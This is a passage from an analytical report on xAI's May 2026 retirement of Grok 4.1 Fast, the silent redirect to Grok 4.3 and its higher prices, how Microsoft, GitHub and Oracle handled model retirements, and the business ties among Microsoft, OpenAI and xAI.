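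By 13 May, xAI planned to redirect requests for the old models to newer ones automatically, so nobody would need to change their code to keep it working, according to its developer guide *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*. xAI did not explain why this was less disruptive than its first notice had indicated. It may have responded to complaints, or the first notice may have been badly worded.

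### How the redirect worked

Every request to xAI's API includes the name of the model that should answer it. After the retirement, the API still accepted the old names but sent the requests to a different model. A company's program could keep requesting grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning and get answers from Grok 4.3 without any error message.

Grok 4.3 is a single model with four levels of reasoning effort: none, low, medium and high. xAI therefore had to choose a level for each name it redirected.

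| Model named in the request | Model that answered after 15 May | Reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Non-reasoning) | Grok 4.3 | None |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning) | Grok 4.3 | Low |
| Grok 4 Fast (Non-reasoning) | Grok 4.3 | None |
| Grok 4 Fast (Reasoning) | Grok 4.3 | Low |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4.3 | Low |
| Grok 3 | Grok 4.3 | None |

These were sensible choices if the aim was to keep response times similar. Customers who had picked a non-reasoning model for its speed still got one that answered at once. The replacement was also about as capable, since Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored only two points higher than the old model on simulated customer support.

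xAI gave customers of the reasoning variant the lowest setting that still involved reasoning, and advised them to choose medium or high if their work needed more. Changing the setting meant editing their requests, which the redirect was supposed to make unnecessary.

The redirect could also break some requests, because Grok 4.3 has a context window of one million tokens, half that of Grok 4.1 Fast. A program that sent 1.5 million tokens of contracts at a time would have exceeded the new limit, and xAI's guide contains no special provision for such requests.

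### The bill for direct API customers

After the redirect, xAI billed requests that still named Grok 4.1 Fast at the Grok 4.3 price of $1.25 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Grok 4.1 Fast had launched at $0.20 and $0.50.

Suppose a company used 50 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens a month.

| | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million input tokens | $10.00 | $62.50 |
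| 10 million output tokens | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| Monthly total | $15.00 | $87.50 |

The company would pay about 5.8 times as much for the same amount of text. The increase was largest for agents that read a lot and write little, such as those that answer questions from long policy documents, because the input price rose to 6.25 times its previous level and the output price to five times.

An extra $72.50 a month is trivial for most companies, but a company that used a thousand times as many tokens would pay an extra $72,500 a month and might not notice until the invoice arrived. xAI warned customers about the price in its guide and recommended choosing a replacement before the deadline. But a customer who had read only the promise that old code would keep working could easily have missed the extra cost.

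Copilot Studio customers pay Microsoft in Copilot credits, at rates that don't depend on xAI's token prices. If Copilot Studio's requests went to Grok 4.3, the extra cost would have fallen on whoever was paying xAI to run the model, presumably Microsoft, unless the two companies had agreed on a different price.

### Which model answered in Copilot Studio

Microsoft still listed Grok 4.1 Fast as a Copilot Studio model on 15 June, a month after the retirement, with no note that it had been retired. The list may have been out of date, so this doesn't prove that makers could still select the model.

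As of 20 June, *What's new in Copilot Studio*, Microsoft's log of notable changes to the product, had no entry about Grok's retirement or a successor. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the log didn't record Grok's arrival in February either. Its May entry about Mistral's model still named xAI as a supported provider.

Microsoft sent administrators a notice when it launched Grok, but no similar notice of the retirement has been found, and neither has a later model list that includes a newer Grok. In September, Shintaku noted that Microsoft's page on connecting Copilot Studio to xAI's models still existed. That suggests xAI remained a provider, but it doesn't show which model was available to makers.

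It is unknown which model answered after 15 May when an agent was set to Grok. The most likely candidate is Grok 4.3 without reasoning. xAI ran the model for Copilot Studio, so if Microsoft's software kept sending the old name, xAI could have redirected those requests like any other customer's. Microsoft wouldn't have needed to do anything, which would also explain why it didn't change its model list.

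xAI may instead have kept the old model running for Microsoft. Its notice covered its own API, and a partner as large as Microsoft could have negotiated a later date. There is a precedent at Oracle, which scheduled Grok 4.1 Fast to remain available to its cloud customers until August.

The agents are less likely to have moved to GPT-4.1, Copilot Studio's default model. Copilot Studio switches to the default when the chosen model is unavailable, but a redirected request gets an ordinary answer, which would have given Microsoft's software no sign that Grok was unavailable. Microsoft could have switched the agents deliberately, but it would probably then have removed Grok from the list.

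xAI's original plan might actually have been better for these customers. If requests to the old model had failed, agents would probably have fallen back on GPT-4.1, which Microsoft considered ready for production. With a redirect, they may have ended up on a model that Microsoft had never announced for Copilot Studio.

### How much notice other customers got

Microsoft handled the retirement of another Copilot Studio model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, much better that same month. It gave makers from 30 April to 30 May to test their agents on newer models before it began moving the agents to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Administrators who needed longer could postpone the move once, until 30 June, by turning on the "Continue using retired models" setting.

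Microsoft also told administrators that agents would keep their settings and connections, but that their answers might differ in tone, formatting or quality. It said usage reports would show the new model's name. Microsoft recommended testing the most important agents first and warning helpdesk staff about the change.

Copilot Studio normally had a setting that let customers keep using a retired model for an extra month. Microsoft offered it for GPT-4o, which it retired on 27 October 2025 but let customers keep until 26 November. Offering this for Grok would have required xAI's cooperation, because xAI controlled the model, but Microsoft could still have told customers about the retirement date.

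GitHub, the software development platform that Microsoft owns, did that with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which it offered in its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. On 8 May it told customers in *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* that it would remove the model on 15 May. It said it had brought the date forward because the model's provider was retiring it.

GitHub's customers had only seven days' notice, but they at least knew that the model was being retired. GitHub suggested GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 as alternatives and told administrators that they might need to enable one. It evidently preferred that customers switch to another supplier's model rather than to xAI's replacement, grok-build-0.1.

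Oracle gave its customers longer. It marked Grok 4 as deprecated on the day xAI retired it, but kept it available until 15 August, according to *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)*. Oracle's *Model Retirement Dates (On-Demand Mode)* gives the same date for Grok 4.1 Fast and suggests Grok 4.3 as the replacement. Customers may not have had the full three months to prepare, though, because *xAI Grok 4 Fast*, the page for another affected model, still listed the retirement date as "Tentative" on 25 May.

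xAI manages the Grok models on Oracle's service, although they run in an Oracle data centre. xAI also ran the model in Copilot Studio, so Oracle is a useful comparison. If Oracle kept to its schedule, xAI was able to support the old models for another three months when a partner's customers needed them.

Grok 4.1 Fast remained available after May in Foundry, where Microsoft manages the Grok models itself. Microsoft's 9 June schedule listed both variants as generally available, with no retirement date. Developers could therefore still get the model from Microsoft after xAI had withdrawn it from its own API.

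Microsoft marked some earlier Grok models in Foundry as legacy on 26 March and retired them on 1 May. It recommended Grok 4.1 Fast as the replacement for Grok 4 Fast. That switch worked for customers in Foundry, but those who made it on xAI's API had to deal with a second change two weeks later.

| Product and model | Notice or warning | Last day or status | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's API, Grok 4.1 Fast | 5 May | 15 May, then redirected | Just under 10 days |
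| GitHub Copilot, Grok Code Fast 1 | 8 May | 15 May | 7 days |
| Foundry, Grok 4 Fast | 26 March | 1 May | 5 weeks |
| Copilot Studio, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | By 30 April | 30 May, or 30 June if deferred | 1 to 2 months |
| Oracle, Grok 4.1 Fast | 15 May at the earliest | 15 August | Up to 3 months |
| Foundry, Grok 4.1 Fast | None needed | Still available on 9 June | No date set |
| Copilot Studio, Grok 4.1 Fast | None known | Unknown | Unknown |

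All of these are shorter than the terms for OpenAI's models in Foundry. Microsoft sets their retirement dates 18 months after launch, with an exception for security problems. GPT-4.1 fits that rule exactly, but Microsoft's June schedule gave GPT-5.2 only a year, which is still about twice as long as Grok 4.1 Fast lasted on xAI's API.

Grok was an experimental model in Copilot Studio, and Microsoft had warned that such models might become unavailable, so customers had no good reason to expect 18 months. But the warning did not prepare them for a different model answering under Grok's name.

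### What a silent change does to earlier tests

Microsoft told customers to evaluate Grok for themselves before using it. Suppose a maker tested an HR agent on Grok 4.1 Fast in April, sending it a hundred typical requests and correcting its instructions until it handled them well. If Grok 4.3 replaced that model in May, the agent would be running on a model the maker had not tested it with.

Without reasoning, both models passed a little under two-thirds of the customer support tasks, but they may have passed different ones, so the similar scores are not very reassuring. At the extreme, the new model could fail 34 of every 100 tasks, all of which the old one had passed, and still have the higher average. The real number is surely far lower, but a single new failure could matter more to the agent's maker than the average, for example if the agent started ordering laptops without asking for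 confirmation.

Microsoft's safety findings have the same problem, because the warning in its June list was only about the non-reasoning variant of Grok 4.1 Fast. If Grok 4.3 was answering by then, makers were using a model the warning didn't cover, and couldn't tell whether it was more or less likely than Grok 4.1 Fast to produce harmful content.

xAI's poor safety results for Grok 4.20, which was released between Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3, had shown that a newer model isn't always safer. Grok 4.3 may have been safer than either earlier model, but customers couldn't know without safety results for it.

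A redirect also bypasses Microsoft's launch assurance that it would evaluate every model before rollout, because the supplier changes the model without Microsoft rolling anything out. Windows Report's *Microsoft Adds Grok 4.3 to Foundry for Enterprise AI Workflows* describes Microsoft adding the model to Foundry, so Microsoft may well have tested it anyway. In Foundry, Microsoft offered Grok 4.3 under its own name, so developers knew which model they were choosing.

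Makers could check for unannounced changes in Copilot Studio by rerunning a saved set of test requests. Saved test sets had been a standard feature since March 2026, and in April Microsoft added a way to run them automatically. A maker who ran the same set every week might have seen the HR agent's results shift after 15 May. That would have been a good reason to stop using the agent until Microsoft or xAI could say which model it was using.

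## What Microsoft and xAI stood to gain

Microsoft gained another model for Copilot Studio, where it charged the same basic rates whichever model a maker chose. xAI gained a way to reach business customers while SpaceX's AI operation was losing billions of dollars a year. The companies' announcements and the published accounts of SpaceX's finances do not show how much money the arrangement brought either company.

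### Grok on Azure before Copilot Studio

Microsoft began selling Grok on 19 May 2025, when it added Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini to Azure AI Foundry (now Microsoft Foundry). Customers could try both for free until early June. After that, Grok 3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Grok 3 and Grok 3 Mini on Azure AI Foundry* (2025).

Microsoft hosted the models and billed customers for them directly, GeekWire reported. A company with an Azure account could therefore use Grok without adding a new supplier or a separate bill. This was useful to xAI, whose best-known business users at the time were Musk's own companies. In a recorded conversation with Nadella at Microsoft's developer conference, Musk said Grok was already doing well in customer support at SpaceX and Tesla, and that xAI looked forward to offering it to other companies.

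Grok 4 followed in September 2025, after Microsoft's cautious private preview. Microsoft charged $5.50 per million input tokens and $27.50 per million output tokens, including its content filter. A thousand requests with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens each would have cost $68.75, compared with $37.50 at xAI's own prices. Paying 83% more seems like a lot for a content filter and the convenience of being billed by Microsoft.

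Microsoft charged no such premium for Grok 4.1 Fast, which Moneypenny listed in February 2026 at xAI's own launch prices. Microsoft may have decided that a cheap, fast model would not sell at a premium, or xAI may have given it a discount. Either way, the list prices don't show how much Microsoft kept.

Microsoft also added Grok to Copilot Studio, offering it to people in HR, finance or customer service who may never have written a program and were unlikely to look for xAI's API.

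### Why Microsoft sells competing models

When Microsoft launched Grok 3, it said it wanted an open and diverse range of models "rather than relying on a single model provider". It moved more slowly in Copilot Studio, where it added Claude in September 2025 but kept OpenAI's models as the default for new agents. It added Grok five months later.

Offering models from several suppliers helps Microsoft keep customers. A company that builds an HR agent in Copilot Studio connects its documents, ordering system and approval steps to Microsoft's software. If another supplier then releases a better model that Microsoft doesn't offer, the company would have to redo much of that work on a different platform to use it. If Microsoft does offer the model, the company only has to choose it from a menu and retest the agent.

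Having several suppliers should also help Microsoft negotiate, because makers can switch to another model if one supplier raises its prices or falls behind. Microsoft has not said it added Grok for this reason, and an experimental model with poor safety results would not have been much of a threat to OpenAI. But Microsoft could use the same arrangement to offer better Grok models later.

Microsoft has since made it quicker to bring in AI suppliers. According to PPC Land (2026), it changed its Data Protection Addendum on 22 May 2026 to let it give a new AI subprocessor access to customer data after 30 days' notice instead of six months. Customers can disable the new supplier until at least six months after the notice. The change did not apply to Grok in Copilot Studio, because xAI was not a subprocessor there, but it is consistent with Microsoft expecting to keep adding models.

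### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Microsoft relies on OpenAI both as a supplier of models and as a customer. Grok could only help with the first.

OpenAI buys computing from Microsoft and also pays it a share of revenue. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. In the next three months, it recorded $10 billion, or about 11% of its revenue. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, noted that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows PC licensing and Surface devices.

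*"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis of how much of Microsoft's AI revenue is tied to OpenAI. The 70% estimate is plausible, since $24.1 billion is 65% of the $37 billion annual rate that Microsoft's AI business had reached in April, although the two figures cover different periods. Even if every maker in Copilot Studio had switched to Grok, Microsoft would still have depended on OpenAI for most of this revenue.

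Microsoft's supply of OpenAI models depends on an agreement that the two companies have revised twice since Grok 3 reached Azure. The terms below come from Microsoft (2025) and Microsoft (2026). Some of the earlier terms were to last until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
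| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs through 2032, with exclusive rights until AGI | Runs through 2032, but is not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell its models | API on Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, though new products normally come to Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until experts verify AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
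| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

The share OpenAI pays is 20%, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). Microsoft also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake it valued at about $135 billion in October 2025, and OpenAI had agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft therefore had good reasons to want OpenAI to do well, even while selling competing models. Keeping OpenAI as the default in Copilot Studio and adding Grok as an option suited both interests.

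Microsoft probably added Grok to be ready in case customers preferred other models or OpenAI's stopped being the best. It did so between the two agreements, when it still had exclusive rights to OpenAI's models, so it was not reacting to losing exclusivity, though it may have seen the change coming. It also did not need Grok to keep Copilot Studio running, since its licence to OpenAI's models was secure until 2032.

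The April agreement made that strategy more valuable. Once OpenAI could sell its models through any cloud company, Microsoft could no longer count on them to bring customers to Azure. A wide choice of models under one bill gave Azure customers another reason to stay.

### What xAI needed

xAI had a large audience but few paying customers. According to theinnovationattorney, SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had 550 million monthly users and only 6.3 million paid subscribers, or about one in ninety. Business customers can be worth much more, since one contract may cover thousands of employees. They are also harder to win, because their lawyers and security teams usually have to approve a supplier first.

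The segment's losses made new revenue important. According to Tunguz, the segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on data centres and on training Grok, more than the $4.4 billion operating profit of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. It lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Microsoft added Grok to Copilot Studio. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reported that SpaceX also spent $7.72 billion on capital investments in AI that quarter.

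Its finances then improved quickly. The loss fell to $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reports that the segment's revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion in the third quarter, when SpaceX reported its first operating profit as a public company. The segment's quarterly revenue had been $813 million a year earlier.

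This growth can't be attributed to Copilot Studio. SpaceX credited mainly new computing contracts, its purchase of the coding tool Cursor and greater adoption of Grok, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). That adoption includes consumers as well as businesses, and xAI had already retired Grok 4.1 Fast by then. According to theinnovationattorney, SpaceX's prospectus gave no separate figure for xAI's API revenue, so even the total from selling models to developers is unclear.

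A preview limited to early access environments in the United States was unlikely to earn much in its first months. xAI probably had more to gain from being included in a product that companies already used. A company that had tried Grok in one agent might later buy more of it, and xAI could tell other customers that Microsoft offered its model.

xAI may also have benefited because Copilot Studio customers had to accept its terms, which gave it a direct legal relationship with companies that might otherwise never have dealt with it. The launch post does not explain whether xAI learned who those companies were or could approach them to sell other products.

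xAI continued to pursue office workers after the model's retirement. In July 2026 it released a Grok plug-in for Excel. Hale (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*, called Grok the latest AI assistant to get one, so xAI was joining competitors that were already there. With a plug-in, xAI can reach Excel users without Microsoft making Grok part of Copilot. Microsoft did that too in September, and Musk wrote on X that Grok would make his spreadsheets and presentations "10 times better", according to Mullick (2026), in *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot*.

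### Who was paid for one request

The new employee's request to the HR agent cost the employer about 12 cents, which went to Microsoft. xAI hosted the model and, at its list prices, would have charged about a cent for the request. If Microsoft paid those prices, it kept about 11 cents for its own software, computing, support and profit. Most of the money spent on Copilot Studio therefore goes to the platform rather than the model, at least when the model is as cheap as Grok 4.1 Fast.

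Microsoft charged no credits for some requests, such as those from employees with a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence or from makers using the test chat, but xAI still had to run the model. If Microsoft paid xAI for each token, it lost a little money on each of these requests and had to recover it from licence fees or other customers.

Those are only illustrations, because Microsoft did not say in its launch post whether or how it paid xAI. It could have paid the list price, a discounted price or a fixed fee. xAI could also have supplied the model free during the preview to attract business customers. The post also contained no mention of xAI billing customers separately.

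It is also unclear which of xAI's data centres handled the requests. Microsoft did not have to run the model on its own machines, which may have suited an experiment that few customers might use. In Foundry, Microsoft had to provide the computing for Grok but could also earn money from it.

### Rivals that do business with each other

When Grok became available on Azure, Musk was suing OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had formed a de facto AI monopoly, GeekWire reported. He was therefore accusing Microsoft of helping to shut out competition while he used its platform to compete with OpenAI.

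Both sides could have used the arrangement in that argument. Microsoft could point out that it sold the plaintiff's own models. Musk could reply that selling a rival's model doesn't prove fair treatment, especially when OpenAI's models remain the default and Microsoft shares in OpenAI's revenue. Whoever was right, Microsoft wanted more models and xAI wanted more customers, and neither had to drop its side of the dispute to get them.

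xAI's dealings with Anthropic are a more striking example. Musk used to call the company "Misanthropic". In May 2026 he agreed to rent it the Colossus 1 data centre, explaining that he had spent time with its senior staff and been impressed by their efforts to make Claude good for humanity. He compared the deal to SpaceX launching satellites for its competitors. Anthropic later took capacity in Colossus 2 as well, and Google, another maker of competing models, also bought computing from xAI, Willison reported.

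Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus quoted in *SpaceX S-1*, a forum thread started by cachecow. The agreement set a lower fee for May and June 2026, while the capacity was being added. The full rate comes to $3.75 billion a quarter, about half of the AI segment's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

No plausible use of Grok in Copilot Studio could have earned xAI as much as it was due from Anthropic. Matching that amount at Grok's launch prices would have required about 556 billion requests a month, each with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens.

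Microsoft also risked much less than Anthropic did by depending on a competitor. Musk reserved the right to take back the computing capacity if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, and Willison pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm. Anthropic would find it very hard to replace that much capacity at short notice. If Microsoft lost Grok, it would still have models from OpenAI and Anthropic in Copilot Studio.

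### How many customers used Grok

In its announcements about Grok, Microsoft does not say how many organisations turned it on in Copilot Studio, how many makers built agents with it or how many requests those agents sent. Microsoft has said that tens of thousands of organisations use its agent-building tools, but that total includes every model and a second product, Agent Builder.

The closest thing to evidence of demand is Moneypenny's February 2026 statement that customer interest in Grok and use of it had "continued to build" since Grok 4 came to Foundry. Moneypenny gave no numbers and was promoting two new Grok models in the same post. Foundry's customers are developers, so their interest is weak evidence of demand from HR departments using Copilot Studio.

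The many conditions for using Grok in Copilot Studio, and its retirement after less than three months, suggest that few organisations used it, though a few large companies could still have sent a great many requests.

Microsoft's later decision to put Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint does not show whether customers wanted Grok 4.1 Fast in Copilot Studio. Microsoft may have seen strong demand in the spring, but it could also have wanted a wider choice of models. The later release involved newer models, a different contract and different users, so Microsoft could have gone ahead even if hardly anyone had tried the earlier model.
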